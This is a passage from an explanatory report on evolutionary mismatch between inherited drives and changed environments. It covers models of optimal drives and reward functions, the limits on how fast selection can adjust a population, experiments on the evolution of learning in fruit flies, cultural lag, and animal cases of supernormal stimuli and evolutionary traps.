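The second term is a drive. It makes choices far from s unattractive for their own sake, and the individual needs no idea why. To see that it works, note that the individual's own evidence puts σ at t, with variance vt. It therefore expects y to be −(x − t)² − vt, and since vt does not depend on its choice, it tries to make

(x − t)² + (λ/(1 − λ))(x − s)²

as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives (x − t) + (λ/(1 − λ))(x − s) = 0. Multiplying by 1 − λ and rearranging gives x = λs + (1 − λ)t, which is the best choice.

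Suppose vs = 1 and vt = 4, so that the inherited estimate is four times as precise. Then λ = 0.8, and the drive has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If s is 10 and the individual's estimate from its own senses is 15, it chooses 11. Judged by its own evidence alone, it gives up (11 − 15)² = 16 units of fitness to satisfy the drive. This is the best choice given both estimates, though an observer who had only the individual's evidence would call it irrational.

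As the individual's own signal becomes perfect, λ falls to zero and only the wish for offspring remains, while as the inherited information becomes perfect, only the drive remains. Rayo and Robson illustrate the cases in between with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many to cross. A strong inherited fear of bears does little harm because there is hardly ever a good reason to approach one, but hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether it is safe depends on the river.

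The model also covers learning from others. Laboratory monkeys are not born afraid of snakes, but they quickly learn to fear them by watching another monkey react fearfully to one. It is much harder to teach them to fear flowers the same way. The model predicts that an animal should copy others more readily where inherited information is precise. The monkeys' behavior fits this prediction, but it would also fit any other theory in which monkeys inherit a readiness to fear snakes.

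### When the best choice moves

Rayo and Robson say their mechanism may no longer be optimal in modern conditions, and they mention contraception, but they don't calculate the loss from such a change. The calculation below extends their example and is this report's own.

Keep vs = 1, vt = 4 and s = 10, and let the optimum σ move a distance d away from 10. The individual's error is λ(s − σ) + (1 − λ)(t − σ). The first part is now fixed, and the second varies with the noise in t, so the expected loss of fitness is

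λ²d² + (1 − λ)²vt = 0.64d² + 0.16.

An individual without the drive, who simply chose t, would have an expected loss of vt = 4 wherever the optimum was.

| Optimum σ | Distance from s | Expected loss with the drive | Expected loss with own signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 7.55 | 2.45 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 10.40 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 23.20 | 4 |

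The figure of 0.16 makes the drive look slightly better than it is, because it holds only if the inherited estimate is exactly right. If s has its usual variance of 1 around the optimum, the average loss in the old environment is 0.8, which is still only a fifth of the loss without the drive.

The two losses are equal when d = √(vt(2 − λ)/λ), or about 2.45 here. Below that, the drive does worse than it did before the environment changed, which is a mismatch by the definition in the previous section, but the individual is still better off with it than without it. Above 2.45, the drive does more harm than good, and the harm grows quickly. The exact numbers depend on the assumption that losses grow with the square of the error.

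Better information would hardly help the individual whose optimum has moved to 4. Even if it learns exactly where the optimum is, it still has the same utility, so it minimizes (x − 4)² + 4(x − 10)² and chooses 8.8. Its loss falls only from 23.2 to 23.04, so almost all of the loss comes from its utility rather than from missing information.

A weaker drive would have caused a smaller loss after a large change. If the inherited estimate had been no more precise than the individual's own, with vs = 4, λ would be 0.5. The drive would stay useful until the optimum had moved by about 3.46, and the loss at a distance of 6 would be 10. A cue that was more reliable in the past supports a stronger drive, which causes a greater loss after a large change.

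### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied the same question by simulation. They take a learning program, a range of environments, a measure of fitness and a large set of candidate reward functions. The program lives many simulated lifetimes with each candidate, learning to collect as much of that reward as it can, and the experimenters record its fitness. The optimal reward function r* is the candidate r that maximizes

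E[F(h)],

where h is the history of one lifetime in a randomly chosen environment, F(h) is the fitness achieved in it, and E is the average over lifetimes. Fitness itself is one of the candidate rewards, so the winner can never do worse than fitness. The interesting results are how much better it does and what it rewards.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, the program moves around a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating adds to fitness, but the program cannot eat while it is thirsty. They compared 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best fitness-based reward also penalized thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties helped. If the reward for not being thirsty is too large, the program keeps drinking at the expense of eating. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the task with a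 search method modelled on evolution and found reward functions that did better still.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, contains a more dramatic case. A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm that it can see only on reaching it. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird builds a model of its world from experience but doesn't remember where it has just been, so it wrongly expects worms where it has found them before. Its average catch over 10,000 steps depended on the reward as follows:

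| What the program was rewarded for | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus actions not tried recently in that place | 408.7 |

The best reward function weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating. A program rewarded for exactly what the experimenters were measuring did far worse than one that moved at random, because it got stuck. This result depends on the learner as much as on the rewards, since a bird that remembered which corridors it had just visited would not need a taste for novelty to find the next worm. Singh and colleagues similarly conclude that such rewards compensate for the agent's limitations, and they cite Samuelson and Swinkels as having a related view.

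Another of their experiments shows why the compensation has to last. The program must open boxes to get food, but in one version the boxes stay empty for the first half of its life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box more attractive than leaving it shut, so the program practised on empty boxes and was ready when food appeared. Engineers often speed up learning with bonuses whose influence fades as the program gains experience. A bonus for opening boxes would have been useless here if it had faded before the food arrived. A drive that persists through a long period without benefit can be very valuable, but it will also persist if the benefit never returns.

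### What the models assume

None of these models follows a population as it evolves. Rayo and Robson call theirs a metaphor for the long-run outcome of selection, and Singh and colleagues search through candidates by computer. All of these researchers assume that selection gets close to the best available design. Samuelson and Swinkels give a reason to think this is plausible for drives. Selection can improve a drive in small steps, by making an animal like something slightly more or less, whereas knowledge would be much harder to build in gradually.

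The limits on the agent are also assumptions. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that their agent uses one rule to interpret all its evidence and does not treat its own urges as information. Rayo and Robson assume that the drive cannot adjust to what the individual perceives, although they acknowledge that real drives do so to some extent. For example, a cold drink is more pleasant to someone who is too hot. The more a drive can adjust in this way, the less a change in the environment should disrupt it.

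The formulas give the agent some wish for success or offspring alongside its drives, so they show only that a wish for descendants alone would usually be inferior. They don't settle whether animals have such a wish as well as drives, and therefore prove less than the second premise claims. A better reason to think that fitness has little direct influence on everyday choices is that offspring are too few, as Robson argues, and arrive too late for an animal to learn much from them.

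This work is still mostly theoretical as an account of human history. Vromen's *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* argues that Robson ignores relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, and that taking them seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. People may, for example, rely on many specialized mechanisms and quick rules of thumb rather than on a single utility function. That would change the economics considerably, but the second premise would still hold, because a rule of thumb also responds to cues.

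The most important assumption for mismatch is that a drive operates in the environment that shaped it. Singh and colleagues scored each reward function on the same range of environments they used to choose it. In the extension of Rayo and Robson's example, the optimum moved while s stayed at 10. In a real population, selection would begin to change s as well, and the size of the loss would depend on how fast s could follow the optimum.

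## How fast is too fast

The third premise of the mismatch argument compares how fast the environment changes with how fast selection adjusts inherited drives. When the best taste for an animal to have changes, animals whose inherited tastes are closer to the new optimum leave more young, and the average taste shifts toward it. A drive therefore falls behind only if the environment changes faster than selection can adjust the drive. Geneticists can calculate the speed of this adjustment from a few quantities that biologists can measure, at least in principle.

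### A population following a moving optimum

Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published the standard model in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended it in 1995. It describes a trait that varies continuously and depends on many genes, such as body size or the date a bird lays its eggs. The strength of a taste for sugar may well be another such trait.

Bürger and Krall (2004) set out the mathematics in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*. An animal's chance of survival is highest when a trait is at its optimum and falls on both sides in a bell curve. Let V be the width of that curve, so a large V means weak selection, and let G be the heritable variance, the part of the trait's variation that comes from genes. In each generation, selection moves the population's average trait value a fraction G/(G + V) of the way to the optimum.

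Now let the optimum move by k per generation. The average falls behind at first, but selection pulls harder as the gap widens. The gap L stops growing when selection closes as much of it in a generation as the moving optimum opens:

L × G/(G + V) = k, so L = k(G + V)/G.

This steady gap is the lag. When V is much larger than G, it is close to kV/G.

A lag also slows population growth. Let r be the growth rate per generation of a population whose average is exactly at the optimum. A lag of L lowers that rate by about L²/2V, so the population can only just replace itself when L²/2V = r, or L = √(2rV). Putting this into L = kV/G gives the highest speed that the population can sustain:

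k = G√(2r/V).

Suppose G = 0.5, V = 50 and r = 0.1, in units that make the non-heritable variance equal to 1. If the optimum moves by 0.02 per generation, the lag is 0.02 × 50/0.5 = 2 (or 2.02 without the approximation). The limit on the optimum's speed is 0.5 × √(0.2/50), or about 0.032 per generation.

| Movement of the optimum per generation | Steady lag | Growth rate per generation |
|---|---|---|
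| 0.01 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 4 | −0.06 |

In the second row, the average animal stays about 1.6 standard deviations from the best value, yet the population grows by about 6 per cent a generation. So human population growth is not evidence that human drives have kept up. In the last row, the population shrinks until it dies out. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) point out in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* that this happens because even the best-adapted individuals are badly adapted by then.

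The same authors point out that, under this formula, weak selection can be more dangerous than strong selection. If V were 200 instead of 50, each step away from the optimum would reduce fitness less, but the population would fall much further behind before selection became strong enough for it to keep pace. The limit would fall to about 0.016. Very strong selection has drawbacks too, because it kills many animals in every generation and uses up heritable variance. A drive that only slightly reduces reproduction can therefore stay out of date for a very long time. At the extreme, selection hardly corrects for a disease that strikes after the reproductive years, however slowly the environment changes.

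Human environments have often changed in jumps, which the model also covers. After a single jump, selection closes the same fraction of the remaining gap in each generation. With the values above, that fraction is about 1 per cent, so the gap halves every 70 generations. Farming began about 400 generations ago, at 25 years per generation. A population whose optimum jumped then would have closed 98 per cent of the gap by now. If the optimum jumped when industrial food arrived six generations ago, 94 per cent would remain. Nobody has measured G and V for a human appetite in these units, so the percentages are only illustrative. They suggest that ten thousand years may be long enough for selection to revise a drive, but that 150 years almost certainly is not.

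### The speeds that real populations can sustain

Bürger and Lynch estimated in 1995 that few populations could keep up with an optimum moving faster than about 10 per cent of a standard deviation per generation. They thought the true limit might be as low as 1 per cent. In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (2025), Pagel, Gardner and Meade narrowed the range by simulating about 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals each. They based characteristics such as heritability and the supply of new mutations on studies of natural populations. Each population had 10,000 generations to settle before its optimum began to move. The simulation then ran until the population died out or had lasted another 240,000 generations.

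Only about 5 per cent of the populations lasted. Their median rate of change was 3 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, but these populations also had about twice the usual supply of new mutations. After correcting for that, Pagel and colleagues arrived at 1.9 per cent, close to the 2.2 per cent that they calculated from theory. They suggest 2 to 4 per cent as a practical limit. (The worked example above has a limit of 2.6 per cent when expressed in the same way.)

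They then compared this limit with 37 field studies of animals, nearly all of them birds, whose seasonal habits might be shifting as the climate warms. In 25 of the populations, events such as egg-laying were happening earlier, at a median rate of 2.2 per cent of a standard deviation per year. For birds with generations of two to four years, that is 4 to 9 per cent per generation, faster than most of the simulated populations could sustain.

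Populations can change much faster than this for a while. In one long breeding experiment, fruit flies changed by around 0.2 standard deviations per generation for 75 to 90 generations, but the breeders discarded most of the flies each generation and then restored the population to full size. Rapid change in the wild can also involve heavy losses. Kopp and Matuszewski cite a drought in which the average beak size of one species of Darwin's finches shifted by 0.66 standard deviations while 85 per cent of the birds died.

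The formulas make two assumptions that may be wrong. They treat heritable variance as fixed, although it can rise as much as fourfold in a large population with a moving optimum, which would help the population keep up. They also assume that selection gets stronger the further a population falls behind. Garnier, Cotto and colleagues (2022) examined other possibilities in *Adaptation to a changing environment* and confirmed that if selection weakens far from the optimum, a population can collapse abruptly once the optimum moves too fast. This could matter for drives, because when a taste already harms an animal badly, a slightly weaker version of it may be hardly any better.

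### Adjustment without genetic change

The breeding birds may be doing better than these limits imply, because some of their adjustment probably involves no genetic change. Many birds lay earlier in a warm spring than in a cold one. This capacity to adjust within a lifetime is called plasticity, and *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) adds it to the model. If the best laying date moves five days earlier for every degree of warming, and each bird lays four days earlier per degree without genetic change, evolution has to account for only the remaining day per degree. The population can then tolerate warming five times as fast as it could without plasticity, provided that plasticity doesn't reduce survival or reproduction.

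In theory, plasticity can greatly increase the rate of change a population can tolerate. Pagel and colleagues mention a prediction that great tits could keep up with warming of nearly 0.5 °C a year if their plasticity is as good as it seems, but only 0.028 °C a year without it. The world is now warming by about 0.02 °C a year.

Such predictions depend on the cue the animal uses. Great tits need to have hungry chicks when caterpillars are most abundant, and they use spring temperature to time their laying. When researchers applied the model of Chevin and colleagues to a Dutch population, it predicted, absurdly, that faster warming would help the birds survive. As Kopp and Matuszewski explain, the researchers blamed their measure of temperature. It was only a proxy for whatever determines the best laying date, and it became a worse proxy as warming sped up. The birds can make the same kind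 of error. Plasticity lets an animal respond to a change without waiting for selection, but the response follows an inherited rule about what a warm spring means, and that rule can become outdated.

### When learning pays

Learning is the most flexible kind of plasticity. Whether a changing environment favours it depends on when the change happens.

Imagine an animal that must choose between two foods, only one of which is nourishing. A fixed preference for the first food succeeds with probability p, the chance that this food is the good one in a given generation. A learner samples both foods when young and then sticks to the one that seemed better, succeeding with probability q. Learning also has a cost c, measured as a loss of success, so selection favours it when

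q − c > p.

Change between generations lowers p, the chance that a fixed preference is right, while change within a lifetime lowers q, the chance that a learned preference is right, because it makes early lessons out of date. Suppose a young animal judges food correctly nine times in ten and learning carries a penalty of 0.05. If the first food is always the good one, p is 1 and the fixed preference does better. If the good food varies at random between generations but stays the same within each life, p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, so learning does much better. If the good food also varies at random from day to day, q falls to 0.5. The learner is then right no more often than an animal with a fixed preference, and it still bears the penalty. Learning does best when the world changes between generations but is steady within a life.

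*Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina, 2023) reports the same pattern in a simulation. Each program predicts the value of foods made of several ingredients. At every step, there is a fixed probability that the ingredients' values switch between two sets. The program starts with predictions halfway between the two sets, and its learning rate determines how far each new experience changes them. To evolve the learning rate, the researchers kept the best tenth of the programs in each generation and replaced the rest with mutated copies of that tenth.

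With no switching, the evolved learning rate was close to zero. As switching became more frequent, the rate rose steeply, peaked, and then slowly declined to zero. When the values switched very often, a program that learned was always adjusting to values that were about to change, so one that kept its initial halfway predictions made smaller errors on average. Unreliable feedback also lowered the evolved learning rate, sometimes to zero. Not learning works fairly well here because the programs start with halfway predictions, and an animal born with badly wrong expectations might gain more from learning.

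### Experiments with fruit flies

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki tested whether learning would evolve in real animals. In an experiment published in 2002, they let fruit flies lay eggs on orange-flavoured or pineapple-flavoured jelly, one of which contained quinine, a bitter chemical. Several hours later, they gave the flies the same choice without quinine. Flies that still avoided the previously bitter flavour contributed more offspring to the next generation. The experimenters selected for learning to avoid each flavour, so a fixed liking for either fruit would not have been enough.

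The selected lines became markedly better at the task within 20 generations. Mery, Pont and colleagues (2007) later showed in *Experimental Evolution of Olfactory Memory in Drosophila melanogaster* that the improvement was fairly general. After more than 100 generations of selection, the flies were also better at avoiding a smell paired with mechanical shaking. But larvae from these lines competed less well for food, and the adults laid fewer eggs when they had to learn repeatedly while poorly fed. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) report a related trade-off in which flies from long-lived lines learned almost 40 per cent less well than usual early in life. These trade-offs may be one reason why wild flies do not learn better than they do.

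In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) tested whether learning would evolve even if the same choice was always right. They bred some lines of flies only from eggs laid on orange jelly and others only from eggs laid on pineapple jelly. In half the lines, the wrong jelly contained quinine for the first three hours, so the flies could learn to avoid it. The other half never encountered quinine and could respond to selection only through changes in innate preference. Each line had 150 adults per generation, and the experiment ran for 47 generations.

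Learning did evolve in the lines that had the opportunity, although a fixed preference would have served them just as well. This was probably because their innate preferences were still far from ideal, so learning continued to help. The inequality above assumes that selection has already produced the best available fixed preference. An animal whose inherited preference is out of date can benefit from learning even in a world that has stopped changing.

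The lines without quinine, which could not learn, show how slowly an inherited preference can change. At the start, the flies laid 42 per cent of their eggs on pineapple. The researchers then bred only from eggs laid on pineapple in all but eight generations, yet at generation 46 these lines still laid only 41 to 43 per cent of their eggs there. In the lines that could learn, the innate preference for pineapple had risen to between 45 and 52 per cent. Among lines selected for orange, however, those that could not learn evolved the stronger innate preference. Learning therefore sped up genetic change towards pineapple but slowed it towards orange, for reasons that Mery and Kawecki could not fully establish. An insecticide accident had destroyed 14 of the 39 lines by generation 46, and the late comparison for pineapple rests on four lines of each kind.

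In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009), Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens used fruit flies to separate the two kinds of change. They varied how well a fly's experience predicted the right choice and how consistently one choice was right across generations. Some combinations favoured learning and others selected against it. Their 2014 experiment, summarized in the review *Origins of Knowledge*, examined what animals find easy to learn. For dozens of generations they paired an unpleasant taste with a colour or a smell, and made some pairings more reliable than others. The flies' learning abilities came to reflect which pairings had been reliable for their ancestors. The ability to learn is therefore partly shaped by past conditions, and an animal may be slow to learn from a kind of evidence that used to be unreliable.

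Learning is also limited because it mostly changes how an animal pursues what it already wants. This makes it a better defence against new surroundings than against an outdated drive. The flies learned to avoid pineapple because quinine tastes bitter to them, and they didn't have to learn to dislike bitterness. If bitter food became the best food available, learning quickly would only make a fly better at avoiding it. Similarly, a person can learn where to find sweet food and what it does to the body, and still enjoy sweetness just as much.

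### How stable was the human past?

The Stone Age climate was unstable, although arguments about human mismatch sometimes assume a long, steady period that ended with farming. Greenland's ice records about two dozen abrupt warmings during the last glacial period, which ended some 11,700 years ago. In many of them, Greenland warmed by around 10 °C within a few decades. The swings were smaller elsewhere, and in the tropics they mainly affected rainfall. Some anthropologists, including Rick Potts, think this kind of instability favoured flexible behaviour in our ancestors over adaptation to any one habitat.

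But some cues stayed reliable as the climate changed. Sweet fruit provided energy in both wet and dry centuries, and falling from a cliff was always dangerous. People would have had to relearn which plants grew nearby and where the animals went, while the reasons for liking sweetness and fearing heights stayed much the same. Under these conditions, the inequality above predicts fixed drives and a lot of learning about how to satisfy them.

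The end of the glacial period brought a steadier climate and, soon afterwards, farming. Human genes kept evolving after that. The best-known example involves lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk. Most mammals and about two thirds of human adults make much less of it after weaning. Fat residues in ancient pots show that people in Europe were using milk thousands of years before the main genetic variant that keeps the enzyme active became common there.

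Whether a change of this kind has had time to happen depends on how large an advantage it gives and how long ago the environment changed. Suppose each copy of a variant leaves 5 per cent more copies per generation than the alternative does. The variant will rise from 1 per cent of the population's copies of the gene to 50 per cent in about 94 generations, or 2,350 years. With an advantage of 1 per cent, the same rise takes about 11,500 years, which is longer than farming has existed. In the six generations since food production became industrial, even the 5 per cent advantage would have raised the variant only from 1 to 1.3 per cent.

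Researchers can now observe such changes directly by comparing DNA from skeletons of different ages. In *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe*, Pandey, Harris and colleagues (2024) searched 708 samples covering 7,000 years for signs of selection. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested 7,244 people from ancient and present-day populations in Europe, Africa, the Americas, and East and South Asia. They found 31 strong signals of selection, many of them shared between regions. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (April 2026) reported that selection was widespread across the region.

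These results are hard to reconcile with Eaton and colleagues' claim that human genes have hardly changed in ten thousand years. Farming changed what people ate, and *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* explains that denser settlements and contact with livestock probably exposed them to more infections. These changes created new selection pressures, and selection continues today, including on how many children people have.

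But the signals are easy to misread, because gene frequencies change without any selection when one population moves into another's territory. The review *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* describes the FADS genes, which help process dietary fats and seemed to have been under strong selection in Native Americans. Ancient DNA showed that this signal was largely an artefact. Mixing between populations can also hide real selection, which is one reason ancient samples are so valuable.

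The bigger problem for the mismatch argument is that most of the well-understood cases concern digestion, skin colour or resistance to disease rather than motives, and being able to digest milk is different from wanting it. A drive such as the taste for sugar probably depends on many genes with small effects, so researchers can infer little about the drive from a rise in one variant unless they know how that variant affects it. Ancient DNA therefore undermines the general claim that people have Stone Age bodies, but it doesn't show how far any particular drive has changed since farming began. For changes of the past two centuries, the third premise doesn't depend on ancient DNA, because six or eight generations are too few for selection to have much effect.

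### Culture as a faster route

People could live on milk before lactase variants spread, because turning milk into cheese or yoghurt removes much of its sugar. Someone who learns to do this can teach a whole village within a year. Culture, meaning the knowledge and habits that people acquire from one another, is by far the fastest way for a large group to adjust to new conditions, because it spreads between neighbours as well as from parents to children, and each generation can add to it.

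Culture also affects how quickly genes change, much as learning did in the flies. Dairying gave an advantage to people who could digest fresh milk, and cheesemaking reduced that advantage.

Copying others has a weakness of its own, which the anthropologist Alan Rogers modeled in 1988. Some individuals learn about the environment for themselves, which takes effort, while others avoid that effort by copying someone. Copiers do very well while they are rare, because most of the people they copy have recently learned for themselves. As copiers become common, they increasingly copy one another and pass on outdated information. They stop spreading when they do no better than the learners, at which point the population is no better off than if nobody copied. Real cultures can escape this result if people copy selectively, for example by imitating visibly successful people or by experimenting when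 a custom stops working.

In 1922, the sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between inventions changing the conditions of life and laws and customs adjusting to them. American factories had been injuring workers for decades before states began to pass compensation laws. Culture also causes most of the changes in the environment in which human drives now operate. The ability to share and improve techniques gave people cheese and later sugar refineries, so faster cultural change brings remedies sooner but also creates more problems to remedy.

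A remedy can also get lost when a practice moves from one society to another. The peoples of Mexico and Central America cooked maize with lime or wood ash, which lets the body absorb the vitamin niacin from it. Europeans took the crop home but did not adopt this way of cooking it. From the eighteenth century, poor people in Spain and Italy who lived mainly on maize suffered from pellagra, a disease of the skin, gut and mind that can be fatal. It later became common in the American South, and only in the 1910s did Joseph Goldberger, a doctor in the United States Public Health Service, trace it to diet. Untreated maize satisfied hunger just as well as treated maize, and the illness took months to develop, so people had little chance of discovering the cause from appetite or everyday experience.

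## The ways a drive can misfire

The fourth premise of the mismatch argument is that some cues no longer predict their benefits, as when people who lived on maize felt full but got pellagra. A drive can go wrong in changed surroundings in at least five ways. A cue can stop predicting its benefit, or an artificial object can exaggerate the cue. A limit that used to hold the drive back can disappear, and an act can stop having its usual result. A new danger can also appear that no inherited fear covers. This last case doesn't quite fit the premise, since a wholly new danger never had a cue that could stop working.

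Biologists have studied animal cases of all five, but the evidence is uneven. Many well-known experiments show that animals prefer something odd without showing that the preference lowers their survival or reproduction.

### Cues that stop predicting a benefit

Sea turtles hatch at night and have to cross the beach to reach the water. *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) explains that hatchlings find the sea by the light of the open horizon, and that lights on beachfront buildings can send them inland. In choice tests published in 1991, the biologists Blair Witherington and Karen Bjorndal varied the colour and brightness of lights and found that hatchlings crawled towards blue light much more readily than towards red.

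*How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019) reports that turtle hatchlings that go the wrong way die of exhaustion or dehydration, or are killed by predators or human activity. It lists long-wavelength lamps, which look amber or red, among the remedies. Hatchlings can't learn from the mistake because they make this crawl only once. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* makes the same point about any trap that an animal meets only once in its life.

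A cue can also fail if it stays the same but the thing it used to indicate gets worse. The chestnut-collared longspur, a small bird of the North American grasslands, nests both in native prairie and in fields of an introduced plant. Lloyd and Martin compared the two habitats in a 2005 study that Robertson and Hutto review. Males arrived and females began laying at about the same time in both, so the birds seemed to find them equally attractive. But predators took more of the nests in the introduced vegetation, and the chicks there grew more slowly and left the nest lighter. Robertson and Hutto count this as weak evidence because the study did not replicate its plots.

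### Exaggerated cues

Herring gulls have a red spot on their yellow bills, and their chicks peck at it to make the parent regurgitate food. In experiments described in 1950, Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the tip, which hardly resembled a gull. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested a related species and found that the striped rod drew more pecks than any of the six models it was compared with. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus.

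Tinbergen's better-known result is that chicks prefer a red spot to spots of other colours, but in his original data they pecked more at a black one. He decided that showing the red model more often than the others had spoiled the test, and he later adjusted the figures without running an experiment to check this. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) repeated the test both with the red model shown more often and with every model shown equally often. Red came first only in the second case, because the chicks lost interest in a model that kept reappearing, so Tinbergen's guess was right.

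None of these results shows that the preference harms chicks. Ross-Smith suggests that pecking at an extremely attractive bill could waste energy, and that chicks need to be able to turn from the bill to the food. But this is speculation, and her chicks quickly adjusted their pecking with experience. An ordinary nest contains no striped rods, and a chick that pecks at the nearest long red thing will usually get fed.

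Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends did similar work on eggs. He decorated about two hundred fake ones and took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*. Delius (1984), in a review of *The Herring Gull and its Egg*, says the main test was whether a gull would roll a dummy back into its nest. The gulls generally preferred bigger dummies, up to twice the normal length, although the largest ones also seemed to frighten them. They clearly preferred a green dummy with dense dark speckles, 50% larger than a real egg, to the real egg itself.

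Delius finds it remarkable that the gulls' favourite egg does not match their own, but adds that herring gulls are under no selective pressure to recognize their eggs very precisely. A rule of "the bigger the better" does no harm if no egg in the colony is ever 50% larger than normal. The gulls probably had this preference all along, and it was harmless until someone made an egg that large.

In jewel beetles, the misfire comes closer to doing real damage. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported that males of one Australian species were trying to mate with "stubbies", squat brown beer bottles with rows of small bumps near the base. Females are also large, brown and bumpy. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts that the two biologists put four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles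 in all, and none left until the biologists removed it. Gwynne and Rentz only suggested that the colour and the bumps were responsible. Testing that would require bottles that differed in one feature at a time.

Some males certainly suffered. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* quotes the original paper on a male that stayed at a bottle while ants bit its genitals, and on a dead male covered in ants about an inch away. It is less clear whether the species suffered. According to KUNC's story, the brewers removed the bumps after learning that bottles were noticeably affecting the beetle population, while a news report by Mitchell (2016) describes an effect on reproduction that did not threaten the species' survival. Neither gives a count of beetles. In Live Science's interview *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, one of the discoverers points out that males need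 little energy to make sperm, so an occasional mistake does them little harm. The population would shrink only if so many males died or stayed away that females went unmated.

The strongest evidence of harm from an exaggerated cue comes from insects that find water by polarized light, like those in the solar panel study. Robertson and Hutto single out two field experiments from 1998. In one, György Kriska and colleagues showed that mayflies are more attracted to some asphalt roads than to a pond or stream because of how the asphalt polarizes light. All eggs laid on asphalt die. In the other, Gábor Horváth and colleagues found that dragonflies preferred pools of crude or waste oil to water, even when suitable water was nearby, and the oil killed those that landed on it.

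### Missing limits, results and fears

Some drives never needed a built-in stopping point because the surroundings supplied one. A fox that gets into a henhouse often kills every bird and eats one or two. In 1972 the zoologist Hans Kruuk described the same behaviour in the wild. Foxes at a colony of black-headed gulls killed far more than they could eat on very dark nights, when the gulls did not fly away. He concluded that a full stomach stops a predator from searching for prey but not from killing prey within reach. This seldom matters, because the other birds normally escape after the first kill, but hens in a henhouse can't. Kruuk's evidence is observational, and surplus killing may do the fox little harm unless a farmer shoots it. Cheap and abundant food has removed a similar limit on how much people eat.

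Pest controllers have deliberately separated mating from reproduction. The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals, and its females usually mate only once. In 1954 American entomologists released large numbers of flies sterilized with radiation on the Caribbean island of Curaçao. Wild females mated with the sterile males and laid eggs that did not hatch, and within months the species had disappeared from the island. If sterile males outnumber fertile ones nine to one and females cannot tell them apart, only one mating in ten produces young. The females' drive to mate worked exactly as before, but it no longer led to enough offspring to sustain the population. Contraception also separates sex from reproduction, though people choose it for their own reasons.

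Robertson et al. (2017) reviewed evolutionary traps that people set for pests and found them effective and highly specific to the target species. This is strong evidence that inherited responses can be used against the animals that have them.

A new danger can harm an animal because nothing in the animal responds to it. Marine iguanas on the Galápagos Islands lived almost without predators for millions of years, until people brought cats and dogs to some of the islands about 150 years ago. In 2007 Thomas Rödl and colleagues reported an experiment in which they chased iguanas that had no experience of such threats. At first the iguanas did not release the usual stress hormone. With experience they began to release it and fled sooner when someone approached, but still at only about a tenth of the distance they would need to escape a cat or dog. The iguanas could learn, but only within a range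 that suited an island without predators. People's readiness to fear snakes but not cars may be a milder example.

### When a misfire is a trap

Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman introduced the term "evolutionary trap" in *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (2002). They used it for cases where people suddenly change an environment, a formerly reliable cue no longer predicts a good outcome, and animals that still follow it survive or reproduce less well. An ecological trap is the special case in which the animal is choosing where to live.

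Robertson and Hutto turned the idea into a test with three conditions:

1. The animals prefer one option to another, or like both equally.
2. Survival or reproduction differs between the options.
3. Animals that take the preferred option, or one of two equally attractive options, do worse than they would have done with another available option.

Robertson and Hutto call a trap severe when animals prefer the worse option, and an equal-preference trap when they fail to tell the options apart, as the longspurs did. A severe trap should do more damage to a population because it draws animals away from good habitat.

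An animal is in a trap only if it chooses a worse option when a better one is available, so a mismatch with the ancestral environment need not be a trap. If the introduced plant replaced all of the native prairie, longspurs would breed less well than their ancestors did, but they would no longer be in a trap, because they would have no better place to go.

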